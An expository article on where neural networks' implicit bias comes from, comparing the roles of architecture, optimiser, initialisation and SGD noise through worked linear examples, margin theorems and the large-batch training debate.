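# Does the architecture or the optimiser decide how neural networks generalise?

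## What does it mean to ask where a network's bias comes from?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, passes them through a series of layers, and outputs an answer, such as a score for each kind of object the photograph might show. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and applies a fixed nonlinear step, the activation function, to the sums. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces every negative sum with zero. The architecture is the network's structure, apart from the values of its weights: the number and kind of layers, the connections between them, the activation function, and any normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing through a layer.

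In supervised learning, a network is trained on examples labelled with the right answer. A loss function measures the gap between the network's answers and the labels as a single number, and training changes the network's weights to reduce that number. Training error is the share of training examples the network gets wrong. Test error is the share it gets wrong among examples not used in training, and a network with low test error generalises.

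Almost all training uses some form of gradient descent. For every weight, the gradient of the loss gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. With θ for the list of all weights, L for the loss and η for the step size, or learning rate, one step is

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old).

Full-batch gradient descent (GD) computes ∇L from the entire training set at each step. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes it from a small random batch, often a hundred examples or so, which makes each step faster to compute but adds a small random error. Momentum adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one, so steps grow when successive gradients point in similar directions. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to rescale the steps so that weights with small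 gradients move about as fast as weights with large ones. An optimiser is any such rule together with its settings.

### The random-label experiment

Functions that fit the training examples perfectly can still differ on other inputs. A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one such function to another, and every learner needs one. *Applying statistical learning theory to deep learning* (Gerbelot, Karagulyan and colleagues, 2023) states this need precisely with a version of the "no free lunch" theorem. For any learning rule that sees m examples with two possible labels, there is a distribution of data that some function labels perfectly, but on which the rule's expected error is at least 1/2 − m/(2|X|), where |X| is the number of possible inputs. When |X| is much larger than m, this bound is close to 1/2, the error rate of random guessing.

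In classical learning theory, the bias comes from limits on which functions a model can represent. A straight line cannot pass through a thousand arbitrary points, so if one does fit a thousand points, they probably follow a real pattern. Capacity measures these limits, for example as the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. When capacity is small relative to the amount of data, the theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error. Modern networks are usually overparameterised, meaning they have more weights than they need to fit the training data exactly. The guarantee then gives no useful bound on the gap, yet these networks still generalise.

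Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that a network can fit its training data perfectly without generalising. They took CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced all 50,000 training labels with random ones. Then they trained ordinary image networks on these labels using SGD with momentum, without changing the optimiser's settings. A small Inception network with 1,649,402 weights reached 100% training accuracy on the random labels but scored 9.78% on test images, where guessing gives 10%. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% in training, and got 85.75% of the test images right. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of random labels without any retuning.

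Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why the experiment shows that the optimiser is not limited to a small, well-behaved part of the network's huge nominal capacity. If the set of reachable functions were small in the classical sense, the network would have had a high training error on random labels, but it did not. The usual explicit aids do not account for the result either. Zhang and colleagues got the 85.75% without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or data augmentation (altered copies of the training images), compared with 89.05% when they used both.

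So capacity alone cannot explain good generalisation. The network can represent functions that fit the true labels and fail on new images, but training does not lead to them. Zhang and colleagues' figures also hint that the architecture matters. A plain fully connected network with three hidden layers had 1,735,178 weights, slightly more than the small Inception, and also fitted the true labels perfectly. It got 52.39% of the test images right, 33 percentage points fewer than the Inception. Both networks were trained by SGD with the same momentum but different initial learning rates, so the comparison is only suggestive.

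Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, had already argued that some hidden preference must affect which solution a network learns. They trained networks with a single hidden layer on handwritten digits. Thirty-two hidden units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as they added more, although on the classical account the extra units should have made overfitting worse. They explained this by arguing that the optimisation steers towards a solution of low "complexity", in some sense still to be identified. Such a preference is an implicit bias because it arises from the training procedure or from the way the weights enter the function, rather than from a term written into the loss.

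They supported this with an often-repeated remark that, for large networks, the vast majority of perfect fits would overfit horribly. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, likewise starts from the premise that most solutions do not generalise. If this is true, the optimiser must somehow favour the few that do. But whether it is true depends on what one counts. A hundred test images with two possible labels each allow 2^100 sets of answers, nearly all of them about half wrong, so most fits are bad if one counts functions. The answer could be quite different if one counts settings of the weights, because many settings can compute the same function.

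### From weights to functions

*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) provides the tool for separating the two counts, the parameter-function map M. It takes each setting θ of the weights to the function f_θ that the network computes. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2020) uses M to define three probabilities. In its experiments, a "function" is the list of labels that the network gives to a fixed collection of training and test inputs, so two networks that agree on all of those inputs count as the same function.

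The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that a network with random weights computes f:

P(f) = ∫ 1[M(θ) = f] P_par(θ) dθ.

Here P_par is the distribution of the random weights, and 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The integral is the share of weight space, measured by P_par, that f occupies.

The Bayesian posterior, P_B(f|S), is the probability of f among those random networks that fit the training set S. When the labels contain no noise, a function either fits S or does not, and Bayes' rule reduces to

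P_B(f|S) = P(f) / P(S) if f fits S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the total prior probability of all functions that fit. Training data therefore delete functions from the prior and leave the ratios among the survivors unchanged. One could in principle sample from P_B by drawing random weights again and again until a draw fits the training data, a procedure known as Guess and Check.

The optimiser probability, P_OPT(f|S), is the probability that training from a random start ends at f:

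P_OPT(f|S) = ∫∫ 1[M(θ_f) = f] P_OPT(θ_f|θ_i, S) P̃_par(θ_i) dθ_i dθ_f.

The initial weights θ_i are drawn from a distribution P̃_par, the optimiser moves them to final weights θ_f that fit S, and the integral adds up the probability of all training runs that end at f. For full-batch gradient descent, which has no randomness after initialisation, the integral is the share of starting points that lead to f. When the optimiser is SGD, this probability is written P_SGD(f|S).

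Comparing P_OPT with P_B makes the question testable. If they are close, training finds each function about as often as random sampling would, and Mingard and colleagues then attribute the bias to the parameter-function map. A large difference would make the optimiser an important source of bias. This inference is weakened because the map also affects P_OPT. The optimiser changes the weights, and the map determines how far and in what direction the function changes as a result.

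### A model with nine settings

The smallest model that shows all this is y = abx, with one input x and two weights, a and b, each of which is −1, 0 or 1. There are nine settings of the weights but only three functions, because only the product ab matters. The slope is 0 in the five settings where a or b is 0, 1 in two settings (both weights 1, or both −1), and −1 in the remaining two. If all nine settings are equally likely, slope 0 has prior probability 5/9 and each of the other slopes has 2/9. The preference for slope 0 comes entirely from writing the slope as a product. The model y = cx, with c equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, has the same three functions but gives each a prior probability of 1/3.

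If we add the training point x = 1, y = 1, only slope 1 fits, and the prior makes no difference. Bias matters when more than one slope fits the data. This can happen if we use the model as a classifier, where a positive output means class A and an output of zero or less means class B. Suppose the single training example is x = 1 with label B. This rules out slope 1 and leaves seven settings, five with slope 0 and two with slope −1, so the posterior probabilities are 5/7 and 2/7. Both slopes fit the training example, but for the new input x = −1, slope 0 gives class B and slope −1 gives class A. For y = cx, each of these slopes would have posterior probability 1/2.

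Guess and Check would reproduce these posteriors, but a local search might not. Suppose that training starts from a random setting, stops if that setting fits, and otherwise changes one weight. One rule moves the weight one unit towards zero, and another flips its sign. The table gives the probability of ending at slope 0 in each case.

| Model and random draw | Guess and Check | Move one weight by one unit | Flip the sign of one weight |
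|---|---|---|---|
| y = abx, weights from −1, 0, 1 | 5/7 | 7/9 | 5/9 |
| y = abx, weights from −1, 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| y = cx, weight from −1, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

In the top row, for example, seven of the nine starts already fit. The other two have slope 1. A one-unit move takes both to slope 0, so 5 + 2 = 7 of the nine end at slope 0, whereas the sign flip takes them to slope −1. The form of the model, the distribution of starting weights and the search rule each change the outcome, and the effect of each depends on the others. That carries over to real networks, but the sizes of these differences do not.

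### What an experimenter can vary

In a real network, an experimenter can change the architecture, the initialisation (the random distribution of starting weights), the optimiser, its settings (such as learning rate, batch size and weight decay), when training stops, the loss function, and the data.

*Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026), a study of image generators, describes the usual division of labour, in which the architecture determines the class of functions and the optimiser selects one function from it. This is correct but incomplete, because the architecture can also influence which function the optimiser selects. The two toy models above had the same class of functions, but the product ab gave one of them a different bias within it. Gerbelot and colleagues make the same point about networks large enough to represent any function on the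 available data. The architecture still matters in these networks, even though it no longer excludes any functions, because it fixes the mapping from weights to functions and so the geometry in which the search takes place. They rank the architecture as the biggest contributor to implicit bias, followed by the geometry of the search in weight space, with initialisation, batch size and step size last. They base this ranking on examples simple enough to solve, many of them linear.

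It is also hard to change the architecture and nothing else. Two architectures seldom have the same number of weights or work best at the same learning rate, and an experimenter who retunes the optimiser for each has changed both the architecture and the optimiser's settings. Zhang and colleagues, for example, used an initial learning rate of 0.1 for the small Inception and 0.01 for the fully connected networks.

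The data belong on the list for a different reason. They determine which functions fit and whether a given bias is useful. A strong preference for simple functions helps only if the true function is simple in the same sense. Sterkenburg and colleagues raise this objection to much of the literature, saying they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual function to good generalisation without an assumption about the problem. Where the bias comes from is a separate question from why it suits photographs or text, and the first can be answered correctly without answering the second.

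Initialisation can be counted with either the architecture or the optimiser, because it appears in the formulas for both, as P_par in the prior and as P̃_par in the optimiser probability. Someone who thinks of training as sampling will count it with the architecture, since the two together define P(f), while someone who thinks of training as a path will count it with the optimiser, since it sets the starting point. Mingard and colleagues report that for ReLU networks the exact form of P_par, within reason, has little effect on P(f). If so, where we count initialisation matters little for the prior, but initialisation could still have a large effect on the trained network.

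In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10, varying only the overall scale of the random starting weights, from 0.1 to 2.5. Under SGD with a low learning rate and batches of 128, training accuracy exceeded 99.5% at every scale, but test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the training set) instead of 300 barely changed the gap. With Adam, at the same learning rate and for 300 epochs, the gap between the best and worst scales was 4.3 points. A well-tuned SGD recipe with a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay and augmentation eliminated the gap and reached 94.2% test accuracy.

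How much the initialisation matters therefore depends partly on the optimiser, which may also explain why it matters. These networks use batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's outputs, so multiplying the weights before it by a constant barely changes the function the network computes. Larger starting weights then have little effect on the prior over functions, but they make each step of SGD smaller relative to the weights it changes. If that is the main mechanism, the apparent change of prior is closer to a change of learning rate. Either way, initialisation doesn't belong solely to the architecture or the optimiser, so anyone who claims that "the architecture" sets the bias has to specify the initialisation too.

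### Three claims about the optimiser

People who say that the optimiser does not matter can mean at least three things.

They may mean that a network can generalise just as well without mini-batch noise, when every step uses the whole training set. Geiping and colleagues (2021) defend this for image classification in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*. Because the claim is only that this is possible, one good example of noiseless training that matches SGD is enough to establish it.

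They may mean that the choice among gradient optimisers matters little, so that SGD, Adam and the rest find much the same solutions. This claim covers many optimisers and tasks, and it needs a measure of similarity, because two networks can have equal test accuracy but make mistakes on different images. Mingard and colleagues report broad agreement with P_B across SGD, Adam and three other variants, with smaller differences that depend on the settings. By contrast, *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (2025) treats the optimiser as a rich source of inductive bias that affects properties such as sparsity (how many weights or features are zero) as well as accuracy.

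Or they may mean that random sampling could replace gradients. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study what they call the "dumbest possible" learning rule, which picks uniformly at random among all the weight settings that fit the data. They prove that this rule generalises under certain conditions. Their result is close to the volume hypothesis, the claim that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well fill far more of weight space than those that do not.

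None of these claims implies the next. If noise is unnecessary, full-batch gradient descent does as well as SGD, but Adam, which rescales every weight's step, might still reach a different solution. The toy model shows a crude version of this. Neither local search rule needs any randomness after the start, yet one reaches slope 0 with probability 7/9 and the other with probability 5/9.

Suppose next that the choice of gradient optimiser is unimportant as well. All of these methods still start at a particular kind of random point and move from there in small steps that lower the loss. Moving in this way could give them all a bias that a random draw would lack. Neyshabur and colleagues held roughly this view in 2014. They replaced SGD with batch conjugate gradient descent, a full-batch method that chooses directions differently, and saw almost identical behaviour. They still concluded that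 the optimisation was directing the network towards good solutions, because they believed that a random perfect fit would be a bad one.

If random sampling generalises well, a network doesn't need any special bias from gradients to do so, but SGD might still have such a bias, and it might help or hurt. The claim that random sampling generalises well is the hardest to test, because a randomly drawn network almost never fits a training set of realistic size. The evidence has to come from very small problems, approximations to P_B and proofs.

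## How do the optimiser and the architecture each shape the solution in cases that can be solved exactly?

With a linear model, pen and paper are enough to follow training from start to finish and see which of the many perfect fits it reaches. Take a model with two inputs and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and give it a single training example, x = (1, 2) with target y = 5. Every pair of weights on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits this example exactly. With the squared loss L = ½r², where r = w₁ + 2w₂ − 5 is the error, the gradient is

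∇L = r · (1, 2).

### One example, three optimisers

Each optimiser starts from w = (0, 0). The gradient always lies along (1, 2), so gradient descent keeps the weights at some multiple c·(1, 2). These weights fit when c + 4c = 5, which gives c = 1, so training ends at (1, 2).

Sign descent uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Both gradients have the same sign here, so the two weights keep a shared value, c, and fit the data when 3c = 5. Training ends at (5/3, 5/3), provided the steps shrink towards the end so that the weights don't repeatedly overshoot the line.

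Greedy coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient. The gradient of w₂ is always twice that of w₁, so only w₂ changes and training ends at (0, 2.5).

Each of these endpoints is the perfect fit with the smallest weights under a different measure of size. Gradient descent minimises the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights), sign descent the L∞ norm (the largest absolute weight), and coordinate descent the L1 norm (the sum of absolute weights).

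| Optimiser | Final weights | L2 norm | L∞ norm | L1 norm | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Sign descent | (1.67, 1.67) | 2.36 | 1.67 | 3.33 | 1.67 |
| Greedy coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |

Adam ends where sign descent does. The gradient of w₂ is exactly twice that of w₁ at every step, and dividing by the root of the average squared gradient cancels the factor of two. (This ignores a small constant that Adam adds to the denominator in practice.)

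Whether any of the three predictions is right depends on the true function. If it is x₁ + 2x₂, gradient descent has found it, and if it is 2.5x₂, coordinate descent has. *From Geometry to Generalization* (2026) notes more generally that a result about implicit bias doesn't by itself imply that one optimiser generalises better than another.

Guess and Check gives a random solution rather than a fixed one. Suppose both weights are drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. An exact fit has probability zero, so we accept near fits and take the limit as the allowed error shrinks to zero. The training example fixes the part of w that lies along (1, 2) and leaves the part at right angles to it as random as before. The accepted draws therefore have mean (1, 2), and their prediction for (1, 0) has variance 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, or a standard deviation of about 0.89. The average of these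 draws matches the solution that gradient descent reaches from zero, but a single draw may be far from it.

Gradient descent corrects the part of w along (1, 2) and leaves the rest unchanged. If it starts from a random Gaussian point instead of zero, its final weights therefore have exactly the same distribution as the surviving draws, so P_OPT equals P_B in the notation of the previous section. The other two optimisers give different distributions. From the same random starts, sign descent's prediction for (1, 0) averages 1.67 with a standard deviation of 0.94, and coordinate descent's averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

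### The same optimiser with squared weights

Now keep gradient descent and change the parameterisation. Write each weight as a square, w_i = u_i², and train the u_i, starting each at 0.01. This rules out negative weights, but the three solutions in the table are all still available. With infinitely small steps, a limit that theorists call gradient flow, the chain rule gives

du_i/dt = −2r x_i u_i, and so dw_i/dt = −4r x_i w_i.

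Each weight now grows in proportion to its own size, and the proportional growth rate of w₂ is twice that of w₁. When w₁ has grown by a factor of g, w₂ has therefore grown by a factor of g². Both started at 0.0001, so they fit the data when 0.0001g + 0.0002g² = 5. This gives g ≈ 158 and final weights of about (0.016, 2.49). The prediction for (1, 0) is about 0.016, close to that of coordinate descent and far from the 1 that gradient descent gave before.

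Here the architecture changed and the optimiser's rule stayed the same, but keeping the original weights and changing the optimiser could have produced the same path of w. Mirror descent is a family of optimisers that measure distance in ways other than the Euclidean one. One member, which uses an entropy function to measure distance, multiplies each weight's step by the weight's current value. With infinitely small steps, it follows dw_i/dt = −r x_i w_i, which is the path above at a quarter of the speed. You can't tell from the path of w alone whether the architecture or the optimiser changed. In models like this, the bias comes from the architecture and optimiser together and cannot be divided between them.

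The starting scale matters as well. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, solved a version that allows negative weights, w_i = u_i² − v_i², with every u_i and v_i starting at α, so that the model itself starts at zero. They proved that if gradient flow on the squared loss reaches a perfect fit, it reaches the one that minimises

Q_α(w) = α² Σ q(w_i/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

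When α is large, w_i/α² is small and q(z) is close to z²/4, so Q_α ranks solutions as the L2 norm does. When α is tiny, q grows almost in proportion to |z| and the ranking approaches that of the L1 norm. For the worked example, the solution is w_i = 2α² sinh(s·x_i), with s chosen so that the weights fit:

| Starting scale α | Final weights | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | (0.016, 2.49) | 0.016 |
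| 0.1 | (0.155, 2.42) | 0.155 |
| 1 | (0.92, 2.04) | 0.92 |
| 10 | (1.00, 2.00) | 1.00 |

At α = 10, u₁ only has to rise from 10 to about 10.025, and v₁ to fall to about 9.975, for w₁ to reach 1. The squares are almost linear over such a short range, so the model behaves as a linear model with fixed features. Theorists call this the kernel regime, and call the opposite limit, where the weights change by large factors, the rich regime.

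The difference can decide whether the model generalises at all. Woodworth and colleagues considered a regression problem with d inputs, of which only r affect the answer. The minimum-L1 solution generalises from a number of examples of order r log d, whereas the minimum-L2 solution needs a number of order d. With 10,000 inputs, ten of which matter, the first needs roughly a hundred examples and the second ten thousand, ignoring constants. But the rich regime is hard to reach. With squared weights, α may have to be exponentially small, and training that starts so close to zero can take very long to make progress, because the gradient vanishes when all the weights are zero. With cubes or higher powers, which correspond to deeper networks, α does not have to be nearly as small.

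In the plain linear model, gradient descent finds the perfect fit nearest to its starting weights, but Woodworth and colleagues show that this rule fails for the squared model. There, the perfect fit nearest to the start, measured in u and v, minimises a different function from Q_α. The two functions agree when α is very large or very small and differ in between.

### More than one example

For linear regression with any number of examples, *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) gives a short argument for why gradient descent finds the perfect fit nearest to its start. Every gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the weights can only move in directions that those inputs span. Only one perfect fit can be reached this way, and it is the nearest one. The gradient of a mini-batch is also a weighted sum of training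 inputs, so SGD arrives at the same solution if it reaches zero loss. Gradient descent with momentum does too, if it starts from zero. In this model, neither mini-batch noise nor the step size affects which function training finds.

The other optimisers are less predictable. Gradient descent, sign descent and greedy coordinate descent are all forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that lowers the loss fastest for its length. They measure length with the L2, L∞ and L1 norms respectively. In the worked example, each found the fit that was smallest in its own norm, but this may not happen with more data. Gunasekar and colleagues trained a model with three weights on two examples, (1, 1, 1) with target 1 and (1, 2, 0) with target 10, using steepest descent in a norm between L1 and L2. The endpoint varied with the step size, and even infinitely small steps didn't lead to the minimum-norm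 fit.

Classification is a simpler case because of the loss. The logistic loss, standard for two classes, approaches zero as the score for the right class grows but never reaches it. If some linear classifier separates the two classes, training can always lower the loss by making the weights larger, so they grow without limit. Only their direction affects the predicted labels. The margin of a direction is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example.

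Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest Euclidean margin, the same classifier that a hard-margin support vector machine computes. The theorem holds from any starting point, but requires linearly separable data, a sufficiently small step size, and a smooth, decreasing loss whose slope decays exponentially. Because of this decay, an example with score s contributes to the gradient with a weight of about e^(−s), so as the scores grow, the examples closest to the boundary supply nearly all of the gradient. The initial weights become negligible compared with the sum of these contributions.

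Convergence to the maximum-margin direction is very slow. The loss falls like 1/t after t steps, but the distance to that direction shrinks only like 1/log t, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps. Soudry and colleagues think this may partly explain why further training can be useful when the training error is already zero. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and its validation error fell from 9.1% at epoch 400 to 8.9% at epoch 4,000, while its validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The loss rose because the growing weights made the network more confident on the images it still got wrong. The theorem doesn't cover this network, and a change of 0.2 percentage points in one run is weak evidence.

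For classification, Gunasekar and colleagues did find a general rule for steepest descent. On separable data with the exponential loss and small enough steps, the method maximises the margin in the norm that defines it, wherever it starts. Suppose the worked example is a classification problem in which x = (1, 2) has a positive label. Gradient descent, sign descent and greedy coordinate descent then converge to the directions (1, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 1), respectively. These solutions can classify new inputs differently. For example, the input (−3, 2) scores 1, −1 and 2, so only the sign descent solution classifies it as negative.

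The solutions that adaptive methods reach are harder to characterise. Gunasekar and colleagues showed that the limit of AdaGrad, a forerunner of Adam, can depend on the starting point and the step size. Full-batch Adam tends towards the maximum L∞ margin, as sign descent does. However, *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam converges to the L2 solution when it processes one example at a time. Batching thus changes Adam's bias even in a linear model, where it does not change the limit of gradient descent. Adam's steps also become proportional to the gradient once the gradients are small compared with the small constant in its denominator. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) shows that the classifier is still close to the L∞ optimum when Adam has begun to move like gradient descent, so an optimiser's current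 behaviour may be a poor guide to the solution it has reached.

### Depth and convolution

In *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) found the same kind of effect in a less artificial architecture than the squared weights. They compared fully connected and convolutional networks, both without activation functions. In a fully connected network, every unit receives every output of the previous layer. A convolutional layer slides one set of weights, called a filter, along the input, so all positions share the same weights. Filters are usually small, but theirs were as wide as the input. Both networks can compute every linear function of the input and no others, so any difference in what they learn must come from how the weights combine.

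When both networks were trained by gradient descent on separable data, the fully connected one converged to the ordinary maximum L2 margin classifier, however many layers it had. The convolutional network tended towards classifiers that are sparse in the frequency domain, meaning that their weights can be written as a sum of waves with only a few frequencies. With L layers, it tends to make Σ|β̂_k|^(2/L) small, where β̂_k is the amplitude at frequency k. For two layers this is the L1 norm of the amplitudes, and the bias towards sparsity is stronger in deeper networks.

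The two networks favour different solutions because they need different sums of squared weights to represent the same function. In both, gradient descent tends towards weights with a small sum of squares among those that classify every example with a fixed margin. Suppose a coefficient β is the product of two weights, a and b. The sum a² + b² is smallest when a and b are equal in size, and it then equals 2|β|. If every coefficient has its own pair of weights, the smallest total is twice the L1 norm of the coefficients, although the penalty on the weights themselves is L2. Convolution multiplies amplitudes frequency by frequency, so each frequency has its own chain of weights and the L1 penalty applies to the amplitudes. In a fully connected network, the minimum depends only on the L2 norm of the whole classifier, so gradient descent still favours a small L2 norm.

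With two inputs, the amplitudes are (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and (w₁ − w₂)/√2, and their absolute values add up to √2 times the larger of |w₁| and |w₂|. A two-layer convolutional network trained by gradient descent therefore has the same bias here as sign descent on the plain linear model. Both classify the worked example with the direction (1, 1). The two biases differ with more inputs, but the two-input case is another example in which changing the architecture has exactly the same effect as changing the optimiser.

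These theorems assume that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. Beyond two layers, the result for convolutional networks guarantees only a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement. The filters are also much wider than those used in practice. The finding that depth has no effect in fully connected networks holds only for networks with one output. Gunasekar and colleagues note that with several outputs, a second layer already changes the bias. *A Unifying View on Implicit Bias in Training Linear Neural Networks* (2020) traces the training paths directly for some simple regression and classification tasks. Fully connected, diagonal and convolutional linear networks that start as the same linear function take different paths under gradient descent.

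### A symmetry that fully connected networks cannot break

Convolutional networks usually beat fully connected ones on images, and people often credit their better inductive bias. In *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) turned this into a theorem. To prove that fully connected networks need more data, they had to assume something about how the networks learn, because a wide enough fully connected network can imitate any convolutional one if some of its weights are zero and others are equal. Some training algorithm could in principle find those weights.

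Li and colleagues rely on a symmetry of fully connected networks. Applying the same rotation of the input space to every training and test input leaves the distribution of the trained network's predictions unchanged, even though the rotation mixes the pixels and would make an image look like noise to a person. The first layer multiplies the inputs by weights, so rotating the inputs has the same effect as applying the opposite rotation to those weights. If the weights start out Gaussian with equal variance, every rotation of them is equally likely. Each gradient step preserves the match between rotated inputs and rotated weights, because the gradient rotates along with the inputs, so by induction the symmetry holds throughout training. The argument covers gradient descent, SGD, momentum and an L2 penalty on the weights, at any depth and width.

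A toy task shows how this symmetry limits generalisation. Each input has d coordinates, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is the sign of that coordinate. Because of the symmetry, a prediction can depend on a new input only through its inner products with the training inputs. After fewer than d/2 examples, at least half of new inputs have their non-zero coordinate in a position that was zero in every training input. Their inner products with the training inputs are all zero, whether the label is +1 or −1, so the network can only guess their labels, and it misclassifies at least a quarter of all new inputs on average.

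The main theorem concerns inputs with 2d Gaussian coordinates, labelled by whether the first d or the last d have the larger sum of squares. Any learner with the rotation symmetry needs on the order of d² examples to get below a certain fixed error. Such a learner does equally well on every rotated copy of the task, so it must be able to learn all of them. Specifying the rotation takes on the order of d² numbers, and each label supplies at most one bit of information. A two-layer convolutional network suited to the task can learn it from a number of examples that doesn't grow with d, and gradient descent on its second layer is enough to find the solution. Li and colleagues also tested a similar task on CIFAR-10 images, where the label depends on whether the first colour channel has a larger norm than the second, and the convolutional networks did consistently better.

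This theorem doesn't cover Adam, because Adam's updates depend on the choice of coordinate axes. The worked example shows this if we rotate the input (1, 2) onto the first axis, at (√5, 0). Gradient descent then ends at (√5, 0), which rotates back to its old answer, (1, 2). Sign descent also ends at (√5, 0), because the second weight now has zero gradient, so after rotating back its answer is (1, 2) instead of (5/3, 5/3). For Adam and AdaGrad, Li and colleagues could prove only a smaller gap, of order d against a constant. Their proof uses a weaker symmetry, that reordering the pixels makes no difference to a fully connected network. In their example task, the network has to distinguish two neighbouring white pixels from two with a gap between them.

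Li and colleagues list gradient-based methods as examples, but their theorem applies to any learner with the symmetry. Guess and Check with Gaussian weights has this symmetry because rotating the inputs leaves the prior over functions unchanged. A fully connected network would therefore need on the order of d² examples for this task even if it were trained without gradients. The handicap comes from the architecture and the distribution of its starting weights, and plain gradient descent does not remove it.

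### Networks with activation functions

*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) provides the closest counterpart of the margin results for non-linear networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by c multiplies its output by c^L for a fixed L, as in a ReLU network with L layers and no bias terms. Larger weights alone can therefore inflate the network's scores, so Lyu and Li divide the smallest score on the training set by ‖θ‖^L to get the normalised margin. They prove that once the training loss falls below a threshold, a smoothed version of this margin keeps rising under gradient descent. It converges to the value at a KKT point, a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum.

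*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) extends this to other optimisers, for networks with smooth activation functions trained with a decaying learning rate. Adam, without the small constant it uses for numerical stability, tends towards a large margin relative to the L∞ norm of the weights. Muon, which treats each layer's weights as a matrix and evens out the strength of its update across directions, does the same for a norm built from the matrices' largest singular values. So the solution still depends on the optimiser in these non-linear networks, at least in the limit of endless training.

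But these theorems are much weaker than the linear ones. A linear classifier's maximum-margin problem has a single solution, whereas a non-linear network can have many KKT points, and Vardi points out that a KKT point need not even be a local maximum of the margin. The margin is also relative to the size of the weights, and for most architectures nobody knows what a small weight norm implies about the function. The theorems also don't cover many standard networks, which are not homogeneous because they have bias terms, or skip connections that carry a layer's input past it unchanged. In 2022, Vardi described the implicit bias of such networks as not well understood.

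Real training also stops after a finite time. Vardi cites an analysis of diagonal linear networks in which the starting scale still determines the solution at a loss as low as 10^(−10), although it makes no difference in the limit of infinite training time. Real optimisers also take finite steps, which in non-linear networks act like an added penalty on large gradients. Gradient flow leaves out this effect.

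## Is the noise in SGD needed for good generalisation?

In linear regression, mini-batch noise doesn't affect which solution SGD reaches. This isn't guaranteed in deep networks, and many researchers came to believe that the noise steers training towards solutions that generalise. The best-known evidence comes from *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* by Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016). They trained six networks with Adam, using either batches of 256 examples or batches containing a tenth of the training set, which give a much less noisy gradient. Training accuracy was close to 100% in nearly every case, but test accuracy was between 0.2 and 5.3 percentage points lower with the large batches.

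### The large-batch debate

Keskar and colleagues also measured how much the loss could rise within a small box around the final weights. For a deep convolutional network on CIFAR-10, their index of this rise was about 9 after small-batch training and 925 after large-batch training. They concluded that large batches lead to sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss steeply, and that sharp minima generalise worse. They argued that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima until they settle in a flat one.

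Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, pointed to a simpler difference. A run with batches 32 times as large makes 1/32 as many updates in the same number of passes through the data. They trained a 44-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and got 92.83% validation accuracy with batches of 128 and 86.10% with batches of 4,096. A higher learning rate raised the large-batch figure to 89.30%, and computing batch normalisation over groups of 128 images instead of the whole batch raised it to 90.50%. Giving both runs the same number of updates raised it to 93.07%, which closed the gap but required 32 times as many passes through the data.

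Shallue, Lee and colleagues (2018) trained 168,160 models for *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training*, tuning the learning rate and momentum separately for each batch size. They found no evidence that larger batches make the final network worse. Larger batches did better when the number of updates was fixed, because they used more data, while smaller batches did better when the number of epochs was fixed, because they made more updates. They also criticised Keskar and colleagues for using the same learning rate at both batch sizes and presumably computing batch normalisation over the full batch, which can itself reduce accuracy.

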